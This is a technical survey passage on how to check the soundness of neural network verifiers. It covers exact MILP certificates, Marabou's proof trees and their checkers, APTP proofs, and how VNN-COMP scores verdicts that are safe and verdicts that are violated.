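Much of the slowdown relative to the default version comes from missing features rather than the arithmetic. For example, exact mode supports only one family of cuts, and it examines about two and a half times as many cases as the floating-point version with the same features. Some of this gap is likely to close. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) made the exact solver 23% faster on the same collection by adding two techniques that floating-point solvers already used, as described in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*. Writing and checking certificates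 takes additional time, but no more than the solving, according to Hojny and colleagues.

SCIP's presolve uses exact fractions, but the VIPR certificate covers only the search on the simplified problem and does not prove that the simplification was valid. A separate method can certify presolve, but only for problems in which all variables are binary and all data are integers, and network encodings have continuous variables and fractional weights. A user who wants a proof about the original MILP would therefore have to turn presolve off, which would probably make the search slower.

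A verifier that does its own branching can still use a commercial LP solver such as Gurobi. It can use the variables' ranges to repair the Farkas vector that Gurobi returns for each leaf, and it needs an exact LP solver only for the few leaves where the repair fails. Some network verifiers, including Marabou, write broadly similar proof trees.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate proves a statement about the constraints in a file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018), which used VIPR to settle cases of the conjecture, warns that implementation errors may make this file differ from the problem the user had in mind. For a verifier, this means the MILP may not describe the network.

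The toy network with the faulty bound u = 0.8 gives a perfect certificate for a false property. The encoding then contains y1 ≤ 0.8·a1 in place of y1 ≤ a1, and likewise for y2. Multiply these two constraints by 5/9, multiply the other two upper constraints by 4/9, and add them up:

```
5/9 × ( y1 ≤ 0.8·a1 )
4/9 × ( y1 ≤ x + 1 − a1 )
5/9 × ( y2 ≤ 0.8·a2 )
4/9 × ( y2 ≤ −x + 1 − a2 )
--------------------------
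        y1 + y2 ≤ 8/9
```

Since 8/9 is less than 0.9, this proves that the MILP for N(x) < 0.9 is infeasible. Every fraction is exact and every variable cancels on the right, so any correct checker will accept the proof, even though N(1) = 1.

The bounds therefore need certificates of their own. Gokavarapu defines an entailment certificate as a list of non-negative multipliers that combine known constraints into the new bound. To prove that a neuron's input z is at most u, the multipliers have to produce z ≤ u or something stronger. Interval arithmetic already provides such a proof, with the sizes of the weights as multipliers on the previous layer's range limits. A bound from an LP comes with dual values, which a checker can repair like a Farkas vector. A bound from a MILP would need a certificate for a whole search tree, so a slightly looser LP bound may be more practical.

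A sound checker has to go through the network layer by layer and prove each bound using only the allowed inputs and the bounds it has already confirmed. Otherwise, the proof can be circular. In the faulty toy encoding, y1 ≥ x, y1 ≤ 0.8·a1 and a1 ≤ 1 give x ≤ 0.8, which seems to prove the bound that caused the error, but the constraint y1 ≤ 0.8·a1 is only valid if x ≤ 0.8 already holds. A sound checker could use only −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 here, and x ≤ 0.8 doesn't follow from that. The same applies to stable neurons. A verifier has to prove that a neuron's input can't be positive before it replaces the neuron's output with zero.

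Current tools provide part of this. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), MIPVerify rounds its intervals outwards, so its initial bounds should be valid if the code is correct. But tightening them with Gurobi can replace a valid bound with an invalid one.

A small independent program could check the rest of the encoding. It would read the network file and the property, write out the constraints again with the proven values of l and u, and compare them with the problem section of the certificate. It should copy the weights as exact fractions. If the MILP file contains the decimal 0.1 instead of the nearby single-precision number that the network stores, an exact solver will prove something about a slightly different network. The program also has to negate the property correctly, and it can't check whether the user specified the right property.

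### Jia and Rinard's three doubts

In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered exact MILP solving as a way to fix complete verifiers but raised three objections, including that solvers with exact or conservative results had limited performance at the time and that nobody had applied them to network verification.

One objection to exact solvers was speed. Jia and Rinard noted that nobody had studied how efficiently an exact solver would handle the large calculations in a neural network, and they expected unsatisfactory performance. The SCIP results weaken this objection, since exact solving took roughly ten times as long as default SCIP on general MILPs, which may still be feasible for small networks. But nobody appears to have published timings of exact SCIP on network verification problems, where the slowdown could be larger or smaller. Network encodings have convenient variable bounds, which make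 quick repairs more likely to succeed, but they also have dense layers with long fractional weights, which make exact LPs slow when the solver needs them. MIPVerify uses Gurobi, so the slowdown its users would notice also depends on how SCIP compares with Gurobi.

Jia and Rinard also objected that an exact solver is not enough if the verifier builds the MILP with rounded numbers. They argued that l and u must also be calculated exactly, which verifiers at the time were not designed to do. Entailment certificates and outward rounding can now resolve this in principle, since a bound only has to be valid, not as tight as possible. But the objection still applies to any verifier that takes l and u straight from a floating-point solver. Adding exact SCIP to such a verifier would produce certificates like the one with 5/9 and 4/9 above.

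The remaining objection was that an exact result holds only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supported this. The objection still holds in full. *No Soundness in the Real World* planted backdoors in networks to test verifiers against deployed behaviour. MIPVerify missed two of them and wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%.

As an alternative, Jia and Rinard suggest a conservative solver based on directed rounding, together with an encoding that allows for the deployed network's rounding errors. On the toy network, if each hidden neuron's output and the final sum could each be off by up to 10⁻⁶, the bound would rise from 1 to 1.000003, which still proves N(x) < 1.1. Jia and Rinard consider this more feasible than exact verification, but the allowance depends on the implementation. Switching to Winograd convolution or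 a lower-precision chip could invalidate the result, so they advise developers to state which implementations a verdict covers.

Jia and Rinard also propose changing the network to eliminate rounding errors. Suppose that all activations are multiples of s₀, all weights are multiples of s₁, and the error in computing a layer is always below E. If s₀·s₁ is more than 2E, the correct result is the only multiple of s₀·s₁ within E of the computed one, so rounding to the nearest multiple recovers it exactly. The deployed network then computes the same values as the exact one, so a certificate for one covers the other. However, this method restricts the network, and at the time of their paper, researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

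## What have proof-producing network verifiers achieved, and what do they still trust?

A verifier can write proofs if it does its own branching and records why it closed each case. Marabou was apparently the first neural network verifier to do this, since Isac and colleagues knew of no other that could back a safe verdict with evidence when they added proofs to it in 2022. Marabou solves linear programs with its own version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, and doesn't need binary variables. It stores the weighted sums as equations, gives every variable a range, and keeps each ReLU as a separate rule f = ReLU(b), where b is the neuron's input and f its output. To split on a neuron, it adds b ≤ 0 and f = 0 in one case, and b ≥ 0 and f = b in the other. A MILP solver makes the same split when it fixes a binary at 0 or 1, so the method would also suit a MILP verifier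 that does its own branching.

### Marabou's proof trees

A Marabou proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds one Farkas vector, whose entries are multipliers for the leaf's equations. The multipliers can have either sign because they apply to equations. Multiplying the equations by them and adding the results gives a single expression that must equal zero at every solution. If the largest value of this expression within the variables' ranges is below zero, the leaf has no solution.

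For the toy network and the property N(x) < 1.1 on [−1, 1], the root of the tree would hold these constraints:

```
E1:    x − b1      = 0        x, b1 and b2 lie in [−1, 1]
E2:   −x − b2      = 0        f1 and f2 lie in [0, 1]
E3:   f1 + f2 − y  = 0        y lies in [1.1, 2]   (the negated property)
```

Without a split, the linear program has solutions such as x = 0 with f1 = f2 = 0.55, because nothing yet connects a neuron's output to its input. Marabou therefore splits on neuron 1. In the inactive case, f1 = 0, so the left side of E3 is at most 0 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which contradicts the requirement that it equal zero. The Farkas vector for this leaf is (0, 0, 1), meaning the proof uses E3 once and no other equation.

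In the active case, f1 = b1 and b1 ≥ 0. Adding E1 and E2 gives b2 = −b1, so b2 cannot be positive. A neuron outputs zero when its input is not positive, so f2 = 0. The left side of E3 is then at most 1 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the vector (0, 0, 1) closes this leaf as well.

The step from b2 ≤ 0 to f2 = 0 uses the definition of ReLU, so no combination of the equations can prove it. Isac and colleagues call such a step a lemma. The proof stores the multipliers that establish b2 ≤ 0, here (1, 1, 0), and the name of the rule that gives f2 = 0. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Another rule on the list uses the fact that a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so if f cannot be more than 5, neither can b.

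Lemmas reduce the number of splits. Without one, Marabou would also have to split on neuron 2, and the tree would have three leaves. A single lemma can also replace a whole tree. Isac and colleagues use a small network that computes ReLU(−2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)), which is always 0. They prove with a three-leaf tree that its output cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5. But the inner ReLU is never negative, so the input of the outer one is never positive, and one lemma shows that the output is 0 without any split.

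Marabou can tighten bounds thousands of times during a search. Storing a separate proof for each new bound would take too much memory, and many of the bounds play no part in the final contradiction. For each variable, Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors, which justify its current lower and upper bounds. When a bound improves, Marabou rewrites the vector so that it still refers directly to the ranges that hold at the start of the case. For example, with 600 variables and 300 equations, the vectors contain 360,000 numbers in total, however many times the bounds change. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference between its two vectors is a Farkas vector for the leaf.

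The checker starts at the root and confirms that the constraints match the query. It then goes through the tree and checks that every split covers both cases of a ReLU in the query, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every Farkas vector gives a contradiction. These checks use only multiplication, addition and comparison. Isac and colleagues point out that avoiding division makes the checker more numerically stable.

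### Wrong proofs and wrong verdicts

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Of the 180 queries, Marabou reported 113 as safe, and its proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected the Farkas vectors of 77 leaves, or about 0.005%. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. The researchers suspect that this query contains equations that are hard to handle numerically, such as ones with very small coefficients.

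They then gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, which solves logical formulas involving arithmetic without relying on ordinary floating point. It proved all 77 infeasible, each in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore produced 77 wrong proofs of true statements. Someone who treated each rejection as a wrong verdict would have discarded 16 safe verdicts, 14% of the total, without good reason.

Isac and colleagues propose using a fast verifier for most of the work and a precise solver for the few leaves whose proofs are rejected. Solvers like cvc5 are very slow at verifying whole networks, but the leaves were much simpler problems, and re-solving all 77 in the test took less than 26 minutes in total. If the precise solver also produces a proof, that proof can replace the faulty one in the tree.

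Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. But Marabou ran without the bound-tightening components that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably excludes any slowdown from disabling them.

These 113 verdicts come closer than most evidence to measuring an error rate, because each one had a proof to check. They all concern small networks from one family, so they are not an independent random sample. Even if they were, finding no errors in 113 verdicts would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6% (0.974¹¹³ ≈ 0.05).

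The checks also left gaps. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++, and computes in floating point. Rounding could therefore make the checker accept an invalid vector, and cvc5 would not catch the error because it examined only the leaves that the checker had rejected.

The other gap is preprocessing, which Marabou runs before it starts to record a proof. Suppose a preprocessing error on the toy network limits b1, b2, f1 and f2 to at most 0.8, and the user asks about the false property N(x) < 0.9. The left side of E3 is then at most 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 in both leaves. The checker would accept the proof, because every step follows from the wrong ranges at the root.

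Marabou can produce these proofs only for piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU and max pooling. On SoundnessBench, the 2023 version's wrong safe verdicts were on networks that use tanh and on vision transformers, so these proofs could not have exposed the errors.

### A checker with a correctness proof

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) replaced the C++ checker with one they could prove correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the theorem covers the same program they ran. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length, which removes rounding from the check.

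The theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. Its proof has three parts:

1. **Leaves.** If a leaf passes the check, its linear constraints have no solution. This uses only the easy half of Farkas' lemma.
2. **Splits.** Every solution of a node's constraints also satisfies the constraints of at least one of its two children.
3. **The whole tree.** If neither child has a solution, the parent has none either. Repeating this argument from the leaves upwards reaches the root.

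The checker also compares every ReLU split with the list of ReLUs in the query. Otherwise, a faulty proof could split on a relation that the network does not contain and leave out some of the network's behaviour. If a check fails, the checker can identify the part of the tree responsible, so the user knows which leaf to solve again.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks. One predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other controls a robot.

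| | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The exact check took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ check on the collision network and 900 times as long on the robot network. Marabou's own solving time is a fairer baseline, and the exact check took four to five times as long as that. This may be acceptable for a few properties of an aircraft controller, but at 25 seconds per image, checking a robustness study of 1,000 images would take about seven hours.

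The averages may understate the checking time, because Desmartin and colleagues left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more. But the program could probably be much faster. It stores vectors as plain lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to use, and the vectors in these proofs are mostly zeros. The researchers did not measure how much of the delay comes from the lists and how much from exact arithmetic. The two networks took about the same time to check despite their different sizes, and the researchers tentatively suggest that checking time grows with Marabou's solving time rather than with the number of neurons.

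The correctness theorem does not yet cover the ReLU lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues wrote code for them but had not proved it correct, so they turned lemmas off in Marabou for the test. Marabou can work without lemmas by splitting more often, but the researchers describe them as key to larger problems. The checker therefore cannot yet fully certify lemma-based proofs for larger problems, where a fast and reliable checker is most needed.

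The theorem also does not cover how Marabou obtained the constraints at the root. The faulty proof of N(x) < 0.9 above would pass even in exact arithmetic, because −0.1 is negative at any precision. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee to the original verification query and the language in which users write their properties.

### Proofs that store only the case split

Marabou's proofs depend on how its simplex solver works, so they are hard to adopt in verifiers that compute bounds in other ways. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) propose a simpler format called APTP ("activation pattern tree proof"). It records only which neurons the verifier split on and which on/off combinations of those neurons it ruled out. They added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

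On the toy network with x restricted to [−0.7, 0.7], the MILP relaxation could not prove N(x) < 0.9, so the search needed two leaves. Leaving aside its declarations, the APTP proof for that search would amount to two lines:

```
neuron 1 off
neuron 1 on
```

The file contains no multipliers, bounds or weights. Duong and colleagues give a slightly larger example with four neurons and these leaves:

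| Leaf | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Neuron 4 off | 8 |
| Neuron 4 on, neuron 2 off | 4 |
| Neurons 4, 2 and 1 on | 2 |
| Neurons 4 and 2 on, neuron 1 off | 2 |

Together these cover all 16 combinations, although the verifier never split on neuron 3. The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. It then builds a MILP from the original network and property, adds the signs listed in one leaf, and runs Gurobi to test whether the result is infeasible. If Gurobi returns "infeasible" for every leaf, the checker certifies the verdict.

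Unstable neurons that do not appear in a leaf keep their binary variables, so the leaf is often a MILP that requires its own search. In the tests, NeuralSAT's proofs had 95 leaves on average, with an average of 601 unstable neurons in each leaf's problem. Proofs from α,β-CROWN had more leaves, 230 on average, but fewer unstable neurons in each, 414 on average.

An APTP file is therefore more like a plan for dividing up the work than a certificate. In the extreme case, a verifier could submit a tree with a single leaf and no splits, and the checker would have to solve the entire MILP. Verifiers like MIPVerify, which pass the whole problem to Gurobi, could submit little more than that, because Gurobi reports how many cases it explored but not what they were.

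### The tests of APTP

Duong and colleagues used eight fully connected networks with 64 to 3,072 neurons and eight convolutional networks with 320 to 3,920. The largest fully connected network has 1.7 million parameters. For each network, they took 25 robustness properties that verifiers had reported as safe, giving 400 problems. They left out ACAS Xu because verifiers can solve it without splitting on neurons, and residual networks because the checker does not support them yet.

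The draft submitted to the conference, also called *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, compares two complete systems. Each had 1,000 seconds to solve each problem, write the proof and check it.

| System | Fully connected (of 200) | Convolutional (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

The system with APTPchecker failed on only 14 problems in one group and 23 in the other. Each network has 25 problems, so the system must have certified at least two verdicts on every network, including the largest. But these totals depend on the verifiers as well as the checkers, because a problem that Marabou could not solve in time also counted as a failure for its checker.

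The conference slides by Duong and colleagues separate the two. They took 54 problems that Marabou had solved, converted the proofs to APTP and timed both checkers. Marabou's checker took 4 seconds at the median and 204 on average, with a maximum of 785. APTPchecker took 3 seconds at the median and 9 on average, with a maximum of 38. (The slides have the labels "mean" and "median" the other way round, which must be a mistake: if half of all times were at least 204 seconds, the mean could not be 4.)

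Solving the leaves again was faster than checking ready-made Farkas vectors. A likely reason is that APTPchecker can skip much of the tree. When it finds a leaf infeasible, it also tries the leaf's parent, which has one fewer restriction. If the parent is infeasible too, the checker can ignore the leaf's sibling and try the next node up. Before it starts, it also removes the binary variables of neurons it finds to be stable over the whole input set. In the draft's tests, skipping nodes raised the number of solved problems by 5%, removing stable neurons by 36%, and the two together by 46%.

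Depending on the configuration, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified 337 to 400 of the problems, and APTPchecker certified 93.7% to 99.4% of their proofs. The draft attributes the uncertified cases to large trees and hard MILPs at the leaves, so they are probably mostly timeouts and are not evidence that the verdicts were wrong.

### Gurobi as part of the checker

The published abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes the checking algorithm as proven correct. According to the draft, the correctness argument assumes that the LP solver gives correct answers. That solver is Gurobi, a floating-point program that MIPVerify users also have to trust.

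With APTPchecker, users still have much less code to trust. The checker has about 800 lines of its own, while verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have around 20,000. If a verifier skips a branch, the checker rejects the incomplete tree. If a bug in the verifier's bounding code causes it to close a case, the checker does not use the bad bound, because the proof contains no bounds.

The toy network with the faulty bound u = 0.8 shows the difference from Marabou's proofs. The verifier reports that N(x) < 0.9 on [−1, 1] and submits the two leaves "neuron 1 off" and "neuron 1 on". APTPchecker computes its own bounds and gives Gurobi the "on" case, in which N(x) = x. Gurobi finds a solution such as x = 0.95, so the checker does not certify the verdict.

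Such a checker could also have caught the average-pooling bug that made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT return the same wrong verdicts, if it supported average-pooling layers and did not use the same library as those verifiers.

APTPchecker may not catch rounding errors in the solver. On the networks that Zombori and colleagues designed, Gurobi lost a 1 in a sum with very large numbers and reported "infeasible". If a verifier makes that error and APTPchecker then calls Gurobi on the same weights, Gurobi may lose the 1 again and confirm the wrong verdict. The draft suggests using several solvers to guard against such errors, but CPLEX and GLPK also failed on those networks.

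Gurobi's rounding errors can also affect the result before the checker reaches any leaf. To find stable neurons, APTPchecker optimises the lower or upper bounds on neurons' inputs. If an error makes an unstable neuron look stable, the leaf checks will miss one of its cases.

The researchers also examined the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. They used a version of about 100 lines that left out the speed-ups and replaced Gurobi's answers with a simple stand-in. CrossHair confirmed the expected behaviour on 58 paths before reaching its time limit. This supports the logic that combines the answers for the leaves but does not test Gurobi's answers.

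Replacing Gurobi at the leaves with an exact solver such as SCIP would close much of this gap, though the stability bounds would need exact proofs too. The extra running time is hard to predict. APTPchecker already timed out on some problems with Gurobi, and exact SCIP is much slower than ordinary SCIP on general MILPs.

### Exact certificates for single steps

Gokavarapu starts from the opposite end, with exact proofs for the individual steps that APTPchecker leaves to Gurobi. One of his examples is a neuron with the input s = −2x − 1/5, where x lies in [0, 1]. To prove that the neuron is always off, the certificate takes the constraint −x ≤ 0 twice and s + 2x ≤ −1/5 once:

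```
2 × ( −x      ≤  0   )
1 × ( s + 2x  ≤ −1/5 )
----------------------
      s       ≤ −1/5
```

A verifier may now remove the neuron's binary variable, and anyone can check that the removal is justified. The same method proves that a cut is valid or that a branch is infeasible. For example, if two neurons in a branch output at most 1/8 each and a violation requires their outputs to total at least 1/3, adding the three constraints gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12.

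In another of his examples, a Farkas vector proves less than the safety property. Two neurons have outputs z1 and z2, and the network is safe if z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. Gokavarapu proves this directly with an entailment certificate, which adds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, each multiplied by 1/4, to z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4, each multiplied by 1. As an optional demonstration, he also gives a Farkas vector against a violation. A violation is any total strictly above 1/2, but linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so the Farkas vector rules out only totals of 7/12 or more. By itself, it does not rule out totals between 1/2 and 7/12. A user who receives only a Farkas vector should therefore check exactly which claim it proves.

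Gokavarapu also proves that the method is complete for linear steps, meaning that if a linear inequality holds throughout a non-empty set defined by rational linear constraints, a rational certificate for it exists. But his examples have only one or two ReLUs and he worked them out by hand, so they don't show how much time or storage a real network would need. His two checking algorithms handle only single steps, so a complete proof needs a further check that the branches cover every case, like the one in Imandra.

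### Smaller proofs and smaller networks

Proof size limits all of these methods except APTP, which leaves more work to the checker. Part of the excess in Marabou's proofs comes from lemmas that the final contradictions do not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac et al., 2025) removes such lemmas. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

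If the savings carried over to the Imandra checker, a 25-second check would take between 3 and 17.5 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the Imandra tests ran without lemmas and so had less to remove. Minimisation also cannot make a proof more reliable, because it shortens the argument from the constraints at the root to the contradiction but does not change the preprocessing that produced those constraints.

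Another way to get a smaller proof is to verify a smaller network. In a method called abstraction, the verifier merges neurons so that the simplified network's output is never below the original's. If the simplified output stays under a limit, the original output does too. Take the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.9x) for x in [0, 1] and the property that its output is below 2.1. Replacing both neurons with one gives 2 · ReLU(x), which is at most 2. A proof of the original property then needs two parts:

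- a proof that 2 · ReLU(x) stays below 2.1, which an existing proof-producing verifier can supply;
- a proof that 2 · ReLU(x) is at least ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.9x) for every allowed x.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) divides the task this way and presents what it calls the first method for formally proving the second part. It describes the work as preliminary. Abstraction also loses precision. In this example, the original network's output never exceeds 1.9, so it is always below 1.95, but the simplified network's output reaches 2, so the verifier can't use that network to prove the 1.95 bound. It would have to undo the merger or find a closer approximation.

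The table compares the checkers. All four concern the exact network, so none of them accounts for rounding when a deployed network runs.

| Tool | What an accepted proof establishes | Arithmetic of the checker | What remains trusted | Largest network handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its C++ checker | Every case in the recorded search is contradictory, up to rounding | Floating point | Preprocessing, the checker's code and its rounding | 300 neurons in the ACAS Xu test; at least 320 in the APTP comparison |
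| Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs | The constraints at the root have no solution | Exact | Preprocessing, the translation of the network into constraints, and Imandra itself | 137 ReLUs, without lemmas |
| APTPchecker | The leaves cover every case, and Gurobi finds each one infeasible | Floating point, in Gurobi | Gurobi's answers and bounds, and the checker's own encoding | 3,920 neurons (convolutional); 1.7 million parameters (fully connected) |
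| Gokavarapu's rational certificates | One linear bound holds, or one set of linear constraints has no solution | Exact | The encoding and the completeness of the case split | Two ReLUs, worked by hand |

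## How do verification competitions treat the two kinds of verdict?

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, requires a tool to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but neither requires nor uses a proof when the tool reports safety. Its organisers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost, then publish the scores.

### The scoring rules

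Each competition instance has a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, a correct verdict of either kind earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. A tool that timed out or answered "unknown" got no points.

The organisers generally don't know the right answer to an instance. If tools disagree, a tool's claim of a violation counts as correct only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A safe verdict counts as correct unless another tool refutes it with a valid counterexample.

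Suppose that a tool has failed to prove a property but answers "safe" anyway, and let p be the chance that another tool supplies a valid counterexample. The expected score is

10 · (1 − p) − 150 · p = 10 − 160p.

This is positive if p is below 1/16, or 6.25%, in which case guessing scores higher on average than answering "unknown". Here p is the chance of being contradicted, which can be much lower than the chance of being wrong. If 30% of such properties are false but the other tools find counterexamples for only a tenth of the false ones, p is 3%. Each guess then scores 5.2 points on average, even though 30% of the guesses are wrong.

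The organisers' scoring method also limits the penalty for guessing. They divide a tool's points on each benchmark (a set of related instances) by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, but a tool with negative points gets 0, the same as a tool that did not take part. A developer whose tool can prove nothing on some benchmark could therefore answer "safe" on every instance of it without risking the tool's overall score.

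A tool can earn points this way without its developers guessing on purpose, because wrong safe verdicts caused by a bug or a rounding error also score as long as nobody refutes them.

Rule changes since the competition began in 2020 have mostly affected formats and penalties. A standard format for counterexamples has been in place since 2022, and the organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after that year's edition. With a higher penalty, a guess must be less likely to be wrong to raise the expected score. A penalty of 100 points would put the limit at a 1 in 11 chance of error, and lowering it to 1 in 100 would take a penalty of 990. In 2025 the organisers also dropped the bonus for speed.

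### How many of the credited verdicts were "safe"?

The competition's regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, and its extended track contains the rest. On the 16 regular benchmarks of 2025, the organisers credited seven tools with 13,112 correct verdicts, of which 7,554 (58%) were safe verdicts. Several tools often solved the same instance, so these totals count some properties more than once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had 2,575 correct verdicts, of which 1,493 (also 58%) were safe.

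More than half of the credited verdicts therefore came with no evidence that the organisers could check. Whether another tool could have refuted them depends largely on how the benchmark's designers chose the properties. For the image benchmark CIFAR100, the designers kept some instances with known adversarial examples, around 18% of the total, to help expose unsound results. If the other tools find all of these adversarial examples, a tool that always answers "safe" loses 18.8 points per instance on average. For a benchmark of vision transformers (ViT), the same team removed every instance on which a strong attack succeeded, and they acknowledge that this version may not be able to reveal unsound verifiers.

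### Two scorings of the same results

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025) told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. Under zero-tolerance scoring, a counterexample counts only if the violation recurs when the organisers run the network. Tolerant scoring also accepts an input that comes within 10⁻⁶ of violating the property. The official ranking uses zero tolerance.

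The tolerant scoring gave no tool any extra credit for finding violations, but it increased the number of wrong answers for five of the seven tools:

| Tool | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Benchmark responsible for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP (sentence classifiers) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
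| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Metaroom (images from a moving camera) |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

A more lenient test leads to more penalties because the leniency applies only to counterexamples, and each accepted counterexample refutes every safe verdict on the same instance. Suppose that one tool reports a violation, another reports safety, and the violation falls short by 10⁻⁷ when the organisers re-run the input. The safe verdict earns 10 points at zero tolerance, because nothing refutes it, but loses 150 points at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

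The five increases add up to 433, which equals the drop in credited safe verdicts from 7,554 to 7,121. Almost 6% of the safe verdicts thus went from correct to wrong because of a change of one part in a million in a test that was not applied to them. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433. Among the other tools, 51 of 6,432 safe verdicts changed, or 0.8%.

In the official scoring, tools could earn points for contradictory verdicts on the same instance. SoundnessBench had 50 instances that year, and α,β-CROWN got credit for a violation on every one. At zero tolerance, NeuralSAT also got credit for 12 safe verdicts on these instances and CORA for 18. The designers had planted a counterexample in every instance, so these 30 safe verdicts were almost certainly wrong, but they earned 300 points. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in such cases. Using them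 here would have kept the wrong verdicts from earning points.

The tolerant scoring can make the opposite mistake and penalize a correct safe verdict. It would accept x = 1 as a counterexample to the true toy property N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷, and any tool that had correctly proved the property would lose 150 points. PyRAT's two extra penalties could be such cases, so neither scoring reliably counts the wrong safe verdicts.

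SobolBox's results on safeNLP are harder to explain by hardware rounding differences alone. On 382 instances, apparently no tool had a counterexample that passed at zero tolerance, although five other tools each got credit for at least 636 violations on that benchmark. This may be because attacks often end at the edge of the allowed set, where storing the input with fewer digits can move it just outside. The published results don't show whether this happened.

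### What unproved verdicts earned

SobolBox looks for violations by sampling inputs and then searching near the most extreme outputs. If the range of sampled and searched outputs satisfies the property, it may return "safe". Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range can be wider than the range found.

On safeNLP, SobolBox had 795 credited safe verdicts and 21 penalties at zero tolerance. If all the penalties were for safe verdicts, 2.6% of its safe verdicts were contradicted, well below the 6.25% threshold, and the safe verdicts earned 4,800 points overall. With the tolerance, 413 of the same 816 answers counted as correct and 403 (49%) as wrong, and together they lost 56,320 points. But because the score for a single benchmark cannot go below zero, SobolBox's overall score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0, and it stayed in last place.

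NNV gained even more from the official scoring on CIFAR100. It had the best result on that benchmark, with 190 safe verdicts and no violations, and so scored 100. α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 with 100 safe verdicts and 29 violations. Under the tolerant scoring, 19 of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong and its score dropped to 0, while α,β-CROWN's rose to 100. Because each tool's points are divided by the best tool's points, unrefuted safe verdicts can lower competitors' scores as well as raise a tool's own.

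NNV's developers describe several methods. One is meant for larger networks and guarantees only that its verdicts are correct with a stated probability. The developers may have used it on CIFAR100. Such verdicts can be useful, but the competition's results list them together with verdicts from methods that aim at proof.

The choice of scoring had little effect on the ranking. Only NNV and nnenum changed position, swapping fifth and sixth place.

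### How many of these verdicts rest on a MILP solver?

The winning tools rely mainly on bound propagation, which computes bounds on the neurons layer by layer without calling an optimisation solver. Some other tools enclose the possible outputs in geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which are simple enough to handle without a solver, or star sets, which usually require solving linear programs. The information about methods in the table comes mostly from the teams' own descriptions.

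| Tool | Main way of reaching a safe verdict | Safe verdicts credited in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branching, plus MILPs for smaller networks | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | Search over neuron states, with bounds and LPs (Gurobi) | 1,382 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 1,122 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branching | 1,074 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 926 |
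| nnenum | Star sets and LPs (GLPK or Gurobi) | 810 |
| NNV | Star sets, or a method with probabilistic guarantees | 747 |

The totals don't show how often a tool called a solver or whether the verdict depended on the solver's answer. But only α,β-CROWN's description mentions a MILP formulation, so if the tool descriptions are complete, at most 1,493 of the 7,554 safe verdicts (20%) depended on a MILP solver.

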